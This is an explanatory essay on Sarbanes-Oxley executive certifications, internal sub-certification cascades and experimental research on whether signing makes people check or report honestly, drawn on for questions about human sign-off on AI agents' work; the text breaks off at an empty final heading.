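# What personal certification regimes teach about human sign-off on AI-generated work

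## What Sarbanes-Oxley makes executives sign

A personal certification is a statement in which a named individual vouches that a piece of work is correct, or that someone has properly checked it, and answers for the truth of that statement. Engineers, bankers, drug manufacturers and the heads of companies whose shares trade on US exchanges all sign such statements, usually for work that other people did. The chief executive of a large company signs for accounts that thousands of employees helped to compile, and could personally redo only a small part of that work. Do people who are required to sign for others' work check it?

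Much of the evidence comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which became law on 30 July 2002 after two accounting frauds. Enron, an energy trader, had gone bankrupt in December 2001. WorldCom, a telephone company, admitted in June 2002 that it had booked about $3.8 billion of ordinary running costs as investments. Jeffrey Skilling, who had run Enron, told congressional committees in February 2002 that he had known of nothing improper. Bernard Ebbers, who had run WorldCom, testified at his trial that he had not known of the false entries. Juries convicted Ebbers only in 2005 and Skilling only in 2006, after prosecutors had used other evidence to show what each man knew.

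Congress responded by making executives sign statements, in advance, of what they had read and what they had done to keep themselves informed. FindLaw's *Please Sign Here*, a guide for company officers, describes the goal as "the buck stops here", meaning that a chief executive should not be able to plead ignorance after the fact. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public companies, believed that investors had lost confidence partly because they suspected officers of paying too little attention to their companies' reports. It had already ordered the heads of the largest companies to swear to their accounts that summer.

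### Internal control, material weakness and restatement

The certification relies on a few accounting terms, including internal control, which means the procedures that give a company reasonable assurance that its financial statements are right. The SEC's *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting and Certification of Disclosure* (2003) describes how the idea developed alongside modern auditing. Auditors once tested transactions in detail. When they moved to testing samples, they had to know how far they could rely on the company's own controls, and well-designed controls let them do less testing.

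Suppose a manufacturer counts a sale when a machine leaves the warehouse. As an internal control, a clerk matches each invoice to a shipping record before the sale enters the books. One December the clerk is away, nobody takes over, and the sales staff enter their own invoices, including some for machines that do not ship until January. The company reports a profit of $10 million for the year instead of the correct $8 million.

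The missing check is a material weakness, a flaw serious enough that it could reasonably let through a material error, meaning one important enough to matter to a reasonable investor. It would have been a material weakness even if every December invoice had been right. When the company discovers the mistake and publishes corrected accounts showing $8 million, the correction is a restatement. A company can have a material weakness without ever restating its accounts, because a restatement requires an actual error.

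### The Section 302 certification, clause by clause

Section 302 of the Act, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, binds executives indirectly, by directing the SEC to write a certification rule. The SEC's *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002) adopted Rule 13a-14 and a matching rule, 15d-14, for companies that report under a different section of securities law. The chief executive and chief financial officer, known as the certifying officers, must each sign a separate certification for every quarterly and annual report. They may not alter the wording, even trivially, or have anyone sign for them under a power of attorney. As of August 2026, the ban on signing by proxy remains in the eCFR, the online federal rulebook, under *Certification of disclosure in annual and quarterly reports*.

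The original form, which the law firm Ropes & Gray reproduced for its clients, has six paragraphs. In the first, the officer states, "I have reviewed this quarterly report". The form does not define a review. As a precaution, FindLaw advises officers to read and understand the whole filing and to be able to give a basis for believing each statement in it. The SEC suggested a lighter review when it estimated the paperwork burden. After consulting law firms and others who help prepare filings, it allowed five extra hours per report for "reading and thinking critically" and assigned a quarter of that time to outside professionals. If the two officers split the rest evenly, each has a little under two hours, on top of whatever attention they already gave the report.

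In paragraph 2, the officer certifies that, based on their knowledge, the report contains no untrue statement of a material fact and omits nothing needed to keep its statements from being misleading. In paragraph 3, the officer certifies, on the same basis, that the financial information fairly presents the company's condition, results and cash flows in all material respects. The SEC deliberately did not tie "fairly presents" to generally accepted accounting principles, the standard US rulebook for accounts. It believed Congress wanted a broader standard, which includes the choice of suitable accounting policies and any further disclosure investors need for a complete picture. Its release cited a 1969 appeals court case, *United States v. Simon*, for the point that accounts can follow the rulebook and still violate the law against fraud.

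Paragraph 4 moves from the report to the process behind it. The officers accept responsibility for "disclosure controls and procedures", a term the SEC coined for how a company gathers everything it must disclose, including non-financial matters such as a lawsuit. They state that they designed these controls so that others in the company would bring material information to them, that they evaluated the controls within the 90 days before filing, and that the report contains their conclusions. The SEC did not prescribe a method of evaluation and recommended only that companies set up a committee to decide what needs disclosing.

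In paragraph 5, the officers state that they have told the outside auditor and the audit committee (the board members who oversee the accounts) about all significant deficiencies in internal control, and have identified any material weaknesses for the auditor. They also state that they have disclosed to both any fraud, "whether or not material", that involves management or other employees with a significant role in internal control. If the manufacturer's clerk had taken a $500 bribe to approve one invoice, and the officers had found out, they would have had to disclose it. In paragraph 6, they confirm that they have indicated in the report whether internal control changed significantly after their evaluation.

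The SEC revised the form in 2003, folding the sixth paragraph into the fourth and extending the officers' responsibility to internal control over financial reporting. The new wording also lets officers state that they designed the controls "or caused" others to design them under the officers' supervision, as in a certification on CapEdge, a website that carries company filings. That wording is more accurate, since few chief executives design procedures such as invoice matching themselves, but it also moves the statement further from what the signer did personally.

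### What "based on my knowledge" concedes

The knowledge qualifier appears only in the paragraphs on accuracy and fair presentation. If the manufacturer's chief executive never heard about the December invoices, the statements in both paragraphs are true even though the report is false. Read alone, these paragraphs would still allow the Enron defence that the executive didn't know.

In its release, the SEC explained that the knowledge qualifier was not meant to change officers' existing obligations, and that the certification creates a new legal duty without changing the standard of liability. A federal appeals court had already held in 2000 that an officer who signs a filing "makes" the statements in it and can be liable for them. The SEC (2002) described the coming rule in stronger terms in a press release of 2 August 2002. Its opening description said that chiefs would certify that reports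 were "both accurate and complete", and did not mention knowledge.

The paragraph on controls makes it harder for an officer to plead ignorance, because the officer also certifies, without any qualifier, that the company had procedures for bringing material information to the officer's attention. If the officer claims not to have known, either the procedures were poor and the officer's evaluation of them needs explaining, or the information did arrive. Carter Ledyard & Milburn's *SOX302 Certifications* (2020) concludes that the certification makes it difficult for the chief executive and chief financial officer to disclaim knowledge, but adds that the rule does not cover lower-level employees who give them back-up certifications. The SEC also warned that it could act against a company with inadequate procedures even if its disclosures were correct.

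An officer who set up sensible procedures, evaluated them and was deceived anyway is still safe from liability. A rule could hardly demand more, since nobody can honestly guarantee the work of thousands of people. But the enforceable duty is then to maintain a system for finding things out, and an officer can meet it with real scrutiny or just with good paperwork.

### Section 906 and its penalties

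Section 906 requires a certification separate from the one under Section 302 for every periodic report that contains financial statements. It appears in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. The chief executive and chief financial officer certify that the report "fully complies" with the reporting requirements of securities law and fairly presents the company's financial condition and results. They may sign a single joint statement.

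The Section 906 statement is not qualified by "based on my knowledge", but its criminal penalties depend on what the officer knew. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet the section's requirements faces a fine of up to $1 million, up to 10 years in prison, or both. If the officer does so "willfully", the limits rise to $5 million and 20 years. The section does not define "willfully" or explain how a person could knowingly certify a false report without also doing so willfully. An officer who unknowingly certifies a false report has made a false statement but committed no crime under Section 906, so the result for an innocent signer is much the same as under Section 302.

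For the first year, some companies sent this certification to the SEC as non-public correspondence, while others printed it in the report. From August 2003, after discussions with the Department of Justice, the SEC required companies to attach both certifications as exhibits so that investors and prosecutors could find them.

### Section 404 and the outside auditor

Section 404(a), like the requirements described so far, relies on self-reporting. Once a year, management must publish its own assessment of whether internal control over financial reporting was effective at year-end, and name the framework it used to judge. If management finds a material weakness, it cannot call the controls effective. Section 404(b) requires the outside firm that audits the company's accounts to give its own opinion on internal control as well, known as the auditor attestation. For the manufacturer, the auditor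 would test whether anyone matched the December invoices, regardless of what the chief executive had signed.

Smaller companies are exempt from the attestation, and more companies may soon be. Goodwin's *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies* (2026) describes a proposal of 19 May 2026 that would require attestation only from companies whose publicly held shares have been worth at least $2 billion for two consecutive years. The current threshold for the largest class of filer is $700 million. The SEC estimates that the change would newly exempt 26.7% of registered companies, according to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations*. The law professor George Georgiev (2026) supports a simpler system but objects that about 81% of the domestic companies in the SEC's analysis would then have no attestation by default. He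 also questions whether Congress gave the SEC authority for so large a change.

Officers themselves would still have to sign under the current round of deregulation, though they could sign less often. Another proposal of May 2026 would let companies report every six months instead of every quarter. American Legal Blogger's *SEC Proposes Optional Semi Annual Reporting Regime* (2026) notes that the half-yearly report would carry the same certification requirements as today's quarterly one. Officers of a company that took the option would certify two regular reports a year instead of four.

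### Why people want a human signature on AI work

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task with little human direction. The manufacturer might have one prepare its quarterly accounts by collecting the invoices, reconciling them with the bank records, drafting the notes and producing a finished document. If the result is wrong, nobody can imprison the agent or take away its licence, and the firm that built it may not know about the job. People who propose that a named human certify such work want someone who can be held legally responsible. They also hope that a person with something to lose will check the work more carefully before signing.

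A certifying officer, like a person who signs off on an AI agent's work, answers for more work than one person could repeat. But the officer can ask the managers below to vouch for their own areas, and those managers have jobs and reputations at stake. An agent can state that its work is sound, but it has nothing comparable to lose if the statement is false.

### Telling diligence from ritual

A ritual sign-off is a signature given without any check that could have changed the signer's decision. It looks the same on paper as a diligent one, and the SEC's fixed wording removes even small differences in phrasing that might have revealed a careless signer. There are four other places to look for the difference.

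- Does signing surface problems? If the process works, people who are about to sign should discover errors and weaknesses that would otherwise have stayed hidden, and some should refuse to sign until someone fixes them. A complete absence of refusals and disclosures could mean that all is well, so it proves little without an independent idea of how many problems exist.
- Does it change the signer's behaviour? Officers who must certify should read more, ask more questions or choose more cautious accounting than they did before, or than similar people who sign nothing. The difficulty is that Congress changed many things at once in 2002, and a scandal can make executives careful without any new form to sign.
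- Do signed statements survive an outside test? The auditor attestation is the most direct one available, because the auditor examines some of the same controls that the officers have vouched for. Restatements provide another, later test. If officers regularly certify controls as effective and auditors then find material weaknesses, the officers' evaluations were not worth much. The proposed exemptions would remove this comparison at more than a quarter of registered companies.
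- Do false signers fare worse than honest ones? The maximum sentence matters less here than what usually happens to an officer's job, pay and liberty after a false certification. The treatment of honest officers matters too. If the market or the board punishes a chief executive for disclosing a material weakness, and nothing happens to one who conceals it, the rule rewards the wrong signature.

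## How signatures are collected down the company

Sarbanes-Oxley requires two people to sign, but at most companies a dozen or more do. Before the chief executive and chief financial officer certify a report, managers below them sign sub-certifications, internal statements that the information from their own areas is accurate and complete. Neither the Act nor the SEC's rules require this cascade of statements, and the forms stay inside the company, so most of what outsiders know about the practice comes from surveys.

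### Why companies ask managers to sign

The practice spread within about a year of the Act. IAS Plus' *Companies requiring "subcertifications" of financial information* (2003) reported on a survey of 555 corporate treasury and finance officials by their professional association. More than two-thirds had to certify the information they supplied, most often account balances and specific disclosures in the notes to the accounts or in management's commentary. Some of them worked for private companies, which the certification rules mostly do not cover.

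Fear was an obvious motive for collecting signatures. Compliance Week, a trade publication, wrote that executives risk prison when they certify, and that their safest course is to have people at every level of the company back them up. The criminal penalties depend on what the officer knew, so a file of signed assurances could help in an investigation by showing that the officer asked and received reassuring answers.

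Companies also had a better reason to collect sub-certifications. The officers certify that they have procedures for bringing material information to their attention, and a sub-certification can be one of those procedures. It sets a date by which a manager must either raise a problem or sign a statement that there is none. At the manufacturer whose clerk was away in December, a supervisor might have told nobody about the unmatched invoices unless a form made them decide whether to report them.

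These two purposes can conflict. An officer who wants to find errors needs managers to report them, while one who mainly wants protection is better off with clean forms. FindLaw warned that sub-certifications could shift final responsibility to someone else or leave it unclear who held it. According to the guide, such statements are no substitute for an officer's own diligence.

The chief executive may rely on the head of a division, who relies on a plant controller (the plant's chief accountant), who relies on a supervisor, and each can point to the signature below. The law firm Carter Ledyard & Milburn describes executives seeking protection in ever more detailed sub-certifications, and questions what good the documents do. Sub-certifiers can still face charges themselves. In 2020, the SEC charged a former Wells Fargo executive partly over sub-certifications she had signed.

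### One quarter's cascade

The most detailed recent account is EY's *Optimizing your sub-certification process for resilience and disruption* (2026). EY, an accounting firm, and the Society for Corporate Governance, an association of company secretaries and corporate lawyers, surveyed 102 companies in November and December 2025 and found that 92% collected sub-certifications every quarter. The share among all listed companies may be lower, because the respondents were Society members who chose to take part and none came from the very smallest listed companies. The survey also describes how companies collect signatures, which is easier to learn than how carefully people sign.

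Suppose the manufacturer is preparing its report for the period that ended on 31 December. The controller, who heads the accounting department, starts with a list of signers. The controller or chief accounting officer runs the process at 57% of the surveyed companies, and the corporate secretary runs it at 22%. Half the companies have 11 to 30 signers, and a quarter have 51 or more.

Most of those signers are senior. Top executives other than the chief executive and chief financial officer sign at 71% of companies, and senior vice presidents sign at 66%. Only 9% include people at manager level. Finance and accounting staff sign at 96% of companies and legal staff at 83%, but sales staff at only 18%. At the manufacturer, the people who know about the missing check are the billing supervisor and the sales staff who entered their own invoices, and a typical list of signers could leave them all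 out. The supervisor's best chance of being included is as a "control owner", the person responsible for a particular control. Half of the companies collect signatures from control owners.

Deloitte's *Internal control over financial reporting (ICFR) series* notes that companies ask who should certify, and to what, when they first have to comply, but rarely reconsider the answers. A company may therefore keep an unsuitable list of certifiers for years.

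#### What the form contains

The manufacturer's form goes out in early January. Most companies (79%) send theirs after the period has ended, and about nine in ten allow two weeks or less for a reply. EY explains that this timing lets signers report matters that come up while the accountants are closing the books, such as an unresolved entry or a new lawsuit. But signers then report any problems close to the filing deadline. By January the manufacturer's draft profit figure already includes the December invoices, and somebody may have told the chief executive the figure.

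Most of the common items on the form are acknowledgments. Signers at 85% of companies confirm that they have complied with the internal controls for their area, and at 82% that they have complied with the relevant rules and regulations. Fewer companies ask about particular events:

| Subject of a specific question | Share of companies |
|---|---:|
| Events after the balance sheet date | 58% |
| Undisclosed issues with suppliers, customers or partners | 49% |
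| Undisclosed dealings with related parties, such as a director's own business | 41% |
| Risks to the company's reputation | 24% |
| Staffing problems, such as high turnover | 10% |
| Use of AI in the disclosure or the signer's information | 3% |

A division's finance chief who has heard nothing about the December invoices can honestly confirm a general statement of compliance with internal controls, but would find it harder to answer "Who matched the invoices to the shipping records in each week of December?" without checking. General wording is also easier to send to everyone, and 68% of companies use the same form for all signers. *Is it time to take a fresh look at disclosure controls*, by the law firm BCLP, recommends instead that a sub-certification fit the person's role and not merely repeat the officers' own certification.

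The staffing question would have been useful at the manufacturer, where the trouble began when a clerk was absent. Few of the forms include a question about AI, so at nearly all of these companies a manager could use an AI system to prepare figures and sign for them without being asked about it.

Signers get little preparation. About 44% of companies give new signers a one-on-one orientation, and the same share have no formal introduction. Only 3% require recurring training. A manager may therefore have to decide alone whether to report three weeks of unmatched invoices on the form.

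#### What happens to an exception

Suppose the billing supervisor tells the division's finance chief about the problem. When asked to confirm that the controls worked, the finance chief answers "no" and explains that nobody matched invoices after 8 December. This answer is called an exception. Companies run the process entirely through software in 57% of cases and partly through software in another 26%. EY recommends software because it keeps a record of the responses, while spreadsheets and emails are prone to errors and make it hard to see what is outstanding.

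At most companies, the finance or accounting department then investigates, often with the lawyers or compliance staff. The manufacturer's accountants compare every late December invoice with the shipping records and correct the year's profit before publication. The company avoids a restatement, as the form's supporters hope, although it may still have to report a material weakness.

A weakness of this arrangement is that the department that prepared the accounts also examines doubts about them. About a third of companies reported no formal process for vetting concerns, or gave some other answer. Without a formal process, the response to the finance chief's exception could range from a phone call to a thorough investigation, depending on who reads it.

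Late forms get similarly informal treatment. Most companies (74%) follow up with the signer directly, and 14% automatically refer the matter to the next level of management. A late form often means only that the manager was busy, but it could also mean that the manager is reluctant to sign. In that case, a friendly reminder the day before the deadline might lead the manager to give a clean answer, when they would have reported an exception in a conversation.

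Many respondents told EY that collecting these signatures had never, or only infrequently, turned up a concern that deserved more work. One added that the process can still prompt discussions and suggested edits to draft disclosures. Few concerns could be a good sign, if managers who know a form is coming fix or report problems beforehand, but could equally mean that managers confirm whatever is put in front of them. The survey had no independent count of problems to show which explanation is right.

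#### What reaches the committees

Sub-certifications should then go to the disclosure committee, the group of executives and senior staff that decides what the company must disclose. In another survey, 96% of respondents had such a committee or something comparable, according to the Society for Corporate Governance's *Disclosure committees continue to evolve to meet new expectations*. Far fewer companies connect sub-certification to the committee's work. EY found that 44% run the two separately, 37% put a summary in the committee's papers, and 1% provide the detailed responses.

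At 26% of companies, the committee can also meet before the forms are complete, and a further 16% do not coordinate the two schedules. The manufacturer's committee could approve the description of the year's sales on Monday and learn of the exception on Wednesday, or not at all. EY recommends linking the two processes more closely so that the committee hears of problems earlier.

The board's audit committee, which sits above the disclosure committee, receives some information about the results at 62% of companies. The most common method, at 29%, is for management to report only anomalous results that may need discussion. At 27%, management gives a high-level oral account, and 12% include a written summary in the meeting papers. Reporting only anomalies saves directors time, but it lets management decide what counts as an anomaly. If the manufacturer's accountants consider the December matter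 closed once they have corrected the profit, the directors may never hear that a control had failed for three weeks.

#### What the chief executive sees

By the time the chief executive signs, 25 forms may have become a single line reporting that all were received and the one exception was resolved. EY gives no figures on what chief executives read at this point, but they are advised to do more than read a summary line. BCLP advises companies to prepare a file of supporting documents, meet with the disclosure committee, and confirm that nothing material has changed between the internal inquiries and the filing. According to FindLaw, the signature should mark the end of a rigorous process that the company can demonstrate.

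It is doubtful that officers met that standard. A guide to internal control, excerpted on the blog of the compliance publisher First Reference, states that in the past most chief executives and finance chiefs signed without rigorously examining controls. This is a practitioner's judgment, given without figures. The law does not require companies to test every important control each quarter, but the guide recommends testing at least some of them that often. The summary line shows the manufacturer's chief executive only that 25 people signed. Testing a control would mean asking to see a few December invoices beside their shipping records.

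### From 2018 to 2025

The Society had asked its members about sub-certification before. Morrison (2018), in *Benchmarking*, reported answers from about 100 companies, and some of those answers can be compared with the newer figures.

| | 2018 report | 2025 survey |
|---|---:|---:|
| 11 to 20 signers | 24% | 31% |
| 21 to 30 signers | 18.5% | 19% |
| More than 50 signers | 19% | 25% |
| One form for all signers | 48% | 68% |

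The rise in the number of signers is small enough to be chance, since each survey covered only about 100 companies. The 20-point shift towards a single form is larger than chance would usually produce in samples of this size, though the two surveys probably covered different companies and the questions may have differed. If the shift is real, companies have moved away from the tailored forms that lawyers recommend.

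The types of signer look much the same as in 2018, when most companies already collected signatures from division presidents, division controllers, the general counsel, and tax and treasury staff. Morrison also noted that some roles commonly vouched for the entire report and others only for their own area, a distinction the 2025 figures do not show. The distinction matters because a tax director who signs for the whole report is vouching for much that tax directors never see.

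### How a warning fades on the way up

Suppose the billing supervisor knows that nobody did the matching for the December invoices. Four people must pass this news up for it to reach the chief financial officer: the supervisor, the plant controller, the division's finance chief and the corporate controller. Each person who knows of the problem passes it on with probability 0.8. Otherwise they think it is minor, assume someone has fixed it, or would rather not bring it up.

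If each person passes a problem up the chain with a probability of 0.8, the plant controller hears about it with a probability of 0.8, the division's finance chief with 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, the corporate controller with about 0.51, and the chief financial officer with 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. Although everyone in the chain is fairly reliable, the officer is more likely than not to sign without knowing about the problem.

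If each of *n* people passes on a warning with probability *p*, the warning reaches the top with probability *pⁿ*. For a warning to have a 90% chance of getting through four levels, each person would have to pass it on about 97% of the time. If each person passes it on 80% of the time, cutting the chain from four levels to two would raise its chance of reaching the top from 41% to 64%.

The 0.8 is an assumption, and in real chains the chance varies with the problem. News of a factory fire will reach the chief executive quickly without any form. A doubtful accounting entry is easier to explain away, and the chance could be far lower if the manager's own boss caused the problem. Lowe, Pope and Samuels, in *An examination of financial sub-certification and timing of fraud*, suggest that subordinates may feel less responsible for reporting a superior's fraud once the superior has certified that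 there is none.

The calculation also shows how little the upper signatures can add. If the supervisor keeps quiet, the plant controller, the division's finance chief and the corporate controller can all honestly sign clean forms. All three are relying on the supervisor's silence, so their forms are not independent evidence that the invoices are in order, though they look like three confirmations to the chief financial officer.

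#### When each level checks for itself

Suppose instead that those three managers each take a fresh sample of invoices and compare it with the shipping records. Each sample has a 50% chance of revealing the problem, whatever the people below have reported. As before, anyone who knows of the problem has an 80% chance of passing it on.

| Person | Chance of knowing if managers only rely | Chance of knowing if the three managers also check |
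|---|---:|---:|
| Billing supervisor | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Plant controller | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Division's finance chief | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Corporate controller | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| Chief financial officer | 0.41 | 0.68 |

The plant controller has a 0.80 chance of hearing from the supervisor. In half of the remaining 0.20, the sample reveals what the supervisor did not report, which brings the total to 0.90. The same calculation applies at the next two levels. The chief financial officer does no sampling in this example, so he or she hears only if the corporate controller knows and passes it on.

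The gap between relying and checking is widest when the supervisor says nothing. If the three managers only rely on the sign-offs below them, the chief financial officer has no chance of hearing the warning. The chance is about 0.62 if they check for themselves, because each of them can raise the warning.

This works only if the checks are independent. If the sales staff also entered false shipping dates, three managers who sample the same database will all find that the invoices match. One of them would need different evidence, such as the haulage company's delivery receipts. Checking also takes time, and no company could have every level repeat the work of the level below. The association Financial Executives International suggests putting the effort into high-risk areas and giving each part of the certification process a clear owner. At the manufacturer, that might mean one independent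 test of late December sales, where a few days' difference moves profit from one year to the next.

A company could also try to shorten the chain by asking only senior people to sign, as many already do. But information from the warehouse would still pass through the plant controller and the billing supervisor before reaching the chief financial officer, and neither of them would have to put anything in writing.

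## What signing does to the people who sign

In the manufacturer's cascade, each manager had a fixed 80% chance of passing on a warning, whether or not they had to sign a form. But asking for signatures could change that chance. If the chance rose to 85%, a warning would get through four levels 52% of the time instead of 41%. If it fell to 75%, the warning would get through 32% of the time. Experimenters have found effects in both directions, depending on how the signer gets on with the boss, who else has signed and whether anyone might check.

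### Effort and trust

*Subcertification and Relationship Quality* (Vance, 2010) tested whether sub-certification makes people work harder on the figures they report to their managers. Participants reported an accounting estimate to a manager. Vance compared participants on good terms with the manager to those on poor terms, and those who had to sub-certify to those who did not.

Subordinates on good terms with their superiors generally put more effort into getting the estimate right, but those who had to sub-certify put in less effort than similar subordinates who signed nothing. Vance's seminar abstract for *Subcertification and Relationship Quality* adds that subordinates on poor terms worked harder when they had to sub-certify. The abstract of the published article mentions only the drop in effort, so the increase is less certain.

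Distrust is a likely explanation. A plant controller who gets on well with the division's finance chief may double-check the December figures as a favour. Having to vouch for them in writing suggests that the finance chief no longer takes the controller's word. The controller may then do only what the form requires. A controller who dislikes the finance chief was not doing such favours anyway, and the form gives that controller a reason to be careful.

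If both halves of the result hold, the effect on a company depends on its mix of managers. Suppose managers on good terms cut their checking from ten hours to eight, and those on poor terms raise theirs from five hours to seven. With 15 signers on good terms and 5 on poor terms, total checking falls from 175 hours to 155. With 5 on good terms and 15 on poor terms, it rises from 125 to 145. The form would then help most at companies where people get on badly. However, Vance measured effort, and more hours do not always produce a better estimate.

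Good relations can also increase bias. *Subordinates as the First Line of Defense against Biased Financial Reporting* (Jollineau, Vance and Webb, 2012) reports an experiment in which managers could ask subordinates for slanted figures. Subordinates who felt close to their manager slanted the figures more, even though the pay scheme made complying costly. Those who saw the request as an ethical matter complied less, especially when the manager wanted to increase reported income. A chief executive therefore cannot simply drop the forms and rely on loyalty, because the loyal controller who works hardest on the estimate may also be the most willing to bias it.

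### When the boss has already signed

Sub-certification also affects people who know that a signed statement is false. Lowe and colleagues tested in an experiment their idea that a superior's signature makes subordinates feel less responsible for reporting fraud. Participants considered a case in which a superior had committed fraud. The researchers varied whether the superior had sub-certified and whether the fraud came to light before or after the company filed its reports with the SEC. Each participant saw only one of the four combinations.

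When the superior had signed, participants felt less personal responsibility and were less willing to report the fraud. Whether the reports were already public made no difference, although the researchers had expected people to think that management would be less interested in investigating after publication.

Diffusion of responsibility is the tendency to feel less obliged to act when someone else could be held to account. If the manufacturer's plant controller told the sales staff to enter the December invoices early, then signed a form stating that the controls had worked, the billing supervisor might conclude that the controller is now responsible for any falsehood. In the experiment, reduced responsibility statistically explained only part of the drop in willingness to report. Fear could explain some of the rest, since a supervisor who speaks up would now be accusing the boss of false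 certification as well as fraud.

The experiment varied only whether the superior signed, so it did not test what happens when the supervisor who knows about the fraud must also sign. That might work better, because the supervisor would have to report the problem or sign a false statement. But few companies in EY's survey collected signatures from staff that junior. The typical cascade requires the potential wrongdoer to sign but not the likely witness, which is close to the arrangement that discouraged reporting in the experiment.

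Participants said what they would do about an imaginary fraud, and such answers can mislead. In studies with hypothetical scenarios, including one by Mary Brabeck (1984), people who scored higher on tests of moral reasoning were more likely to blow the whistle. Marcia Miceli, Janelle Dozier and Janet Near (1991) found the opposite in actual decisions. A drop in stated willingness is still a warning sign, but it does not show how many real reports a company would lose.

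Working managers also seem to shift responsibility to others. *Effectiveness of Formal and Informal Controls in Deterring Misreporting* (2026) describes a survey of 145 middle managers at US manufacturing firms. Managers with more delegated authority misreported more. "Displacement of responsibility", or attributing their own acts to a superior, a policy or a system, partly explained this link. Formal whistleblowing arrangements weakened that link, but among managers who strongly displaced responsibility, they were associated with more misreporting. A survey cannot show whether the excuse came before the misreporting, and a manager who has already misreported has a reason to adopt it afterwards.

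### A private signature and a failing project

Nicole Ang and Mandy Cheng, accounting researchers at UNSW Australia, found the clearest benefit from a signature, but under conditions unlike those of Sarbanes-Oxley. CPA Practice Advisor's *How Self-Certification Fosters Employee Honesty* (2016) describes their main experiment, in which 103 graduate business students played managers who had promoted a project and now had to decide whether to continue it. The experiment focused on projects that were doing badly and were unlikely to become profitable. Ending such a project would probably help the company but hurt the manager personally.

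Students had to decide whether to end a failing project. Some initialled a short statement accepting responsibility for their decision, while the others ticked a box. All of them knew that nobody else had the information needed to judge the decision, and the signers knew that their statements would be filed unread. Even so, 53% of signers ended the project, compared with about 29% of the others.

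Fear of being caught cannot explain the difference, because there was no penalty and no reader. Anticipated guilt can explain it, since people expect to feel bad about signing for a choice they know to be selfish and so avoid making it. *Perceptions, Intentions, and Cheating* reports that people in a related laboratory experiment cheated less when they had to announce in advance what they would do. Independent evaluators were also more likely to see an act as dishonest if the person had announced it first. An explicit statement makes it harder for people to see their own behaviour favourably, which is a further argument for asking signers specific questions.

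Ang and Cheng's groups were small. Fifteen signers chose to continue, and if they were the other 47%, only about 32 signers faced a failing project. If the comparison group was about the same size, the gap of 24 percentage points has a margin of error almost as large, so the true effect could be anywhere from close to zero to nearly 50 points.

The students then learned that a year had passed and the projects were still failing. Of the 15 signers who had chosen to continue, 14 chose to continue again, and they were significantly more likely to persist than people who had continued without signing. Ang and Cheng attribute this to self-justification. Someone who has signed for a bad decision can relieve the discomfort by insisting it was a good one, and changing course would mean admitting it was bad.

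Another possible explanation involves no change of mind. Suppose 29% of people would end the project anyway, 24% would end it only if they had to sign, and 47% would never end it. Everyone who signs and continues then belongs to the 47%. About a third of those who continue without signing would have ended the project if they had had to sign, and they may well give up a year later. Signers would look more stubborn in the second year simply because the people a signature could persuade had already ended the project.

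The two explanations have different implications for quarterly certification. If signing leads people to justify what they signed, a finance chief who confirmed in October that the controls worked will find it harder to report in January that they had been failing since summer. If signing only screens some people out, asking again does no harm, but it does little good with those who remain.

In a second experiment, Ang and Cheng told 49 other participants that there was a 5% chance that internal auditors would review their decision and report to their superior. This time, they found no benefit from certification. They concluded that an appeal to conscience is fragile and that ordinary monitoring can overwhelm it, perhaps because people start to think about the odds of being caught instead of what they ought to do. But with so few participants, the experiment was probably more likely to miss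 an effect as large as the earlier one than to detect it, so certification may still have helped.

If the finding is right, any good a Sarbanes-Oxley signature does would have to come mostly from the consequences attached to it. No such signature is private, because other people collect the sub-certifications, auditors examine the accounts, and the certifying officers face criminal penalties.

### Whether signing first makes people honest

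The best-known claim about signatures and honesty was that people report more honestly when they sign a form at the top rather than at the end. Shu, Mazar and colleagues (2012) argued in *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient and Decreases Dishonest Self-reports* that signing at the top would bring morality to mind before people were tempted to lie, whereas a signature at the end comes too late, after they have lied and excused themselves.

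In the first experiment, 101 students and university employees solved number puzzles for a dollar each and reported their own scores on a mock tax form. The reported share who overstated their scores was 37% when the signature was at the top, 79% when it was at the bottom and 64% with no signature. A second laboratory experiment, with 60 people, had a similar result. In a third, customers of a car insurer supposedly reported driving about 2,400 more miles per car when they signed at the top, although higher mileage could raise their premiums. Moving the signature to the top of a form cost almost nothing, though governments spent time and money putting the change into practice.

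*Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reported six new studies with 5,794 participants. Its co-authors included all five from the 2012 paper. Participants rolled dice, unscrambled words or solved number puzzles, and could earn more by exaggerating their results. Signing at the beginning rather than the end made no detectable difference in any study. The largest laboratory test repeated the 2012 puzzle experiment with 1,235 people instead of 101. In the original, the groups had differed by about one standard deviation in how much they overclaimed, a very large effect, but in the repeat they differed by 0.04 standard deviations.

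Kristal and colleagues also noticed that the two groups in the insurance data had odometer readings that differed by about 15,000 miles before anyone received the new form. They suspected that the random assignment had failed, and they published the data.

In August 2021, the researchers behind the blog Data Colada, working with an anonymous team, concluded that somebody had fabricated the data, though they could not tell who. Customers in the data were as likely to have driven 40,000 miles between odometer readings as 10,000 or 500, and none had driven more than 50,000. Real mileages cluster around a middle value. Nobody seemed to have rounded their new odometer reading either, although many people round large numbers when they write them down. The pattern fitted a random number generator. The journal retracted the paper in September.

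In 2023, Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson presented evidence in *Data Falsificada (Part 1)* that somebody had also tampered with the first puzzle experiment, by moving participants' rows from one group to another in the spreadsheet. Lee, Mao and Paulus reported in the *Harvard Crimson* that in May 2025 Harvard revoked the tenure of Francesca Gino, the co-author who had handled that experiment's data. Gino maintains her innocence, according to Poets & Quants (2025), and has sued the university. In July 2026, Simonsohn noted in *Metadata Falsificada* that a trial was scheduled for December.

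Designers of certifications should no longer expect a benefit from moving the signature line. But the failed replications compared two positions for a signature, and Kristal and colleagues said explicitly that they were making no claim about signing versus not signing.

Promises made before a task have better support. Janis Zickfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, tested 21 oaths on more than 21,000 people who played a tax game for money. Ten of the oaths raised honest reporting by a modest 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. By contrast, signers usually receive a sub-certification after the quarter has ended, when it is too late to match December's invoices within the month.

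### Answering for the method or the result

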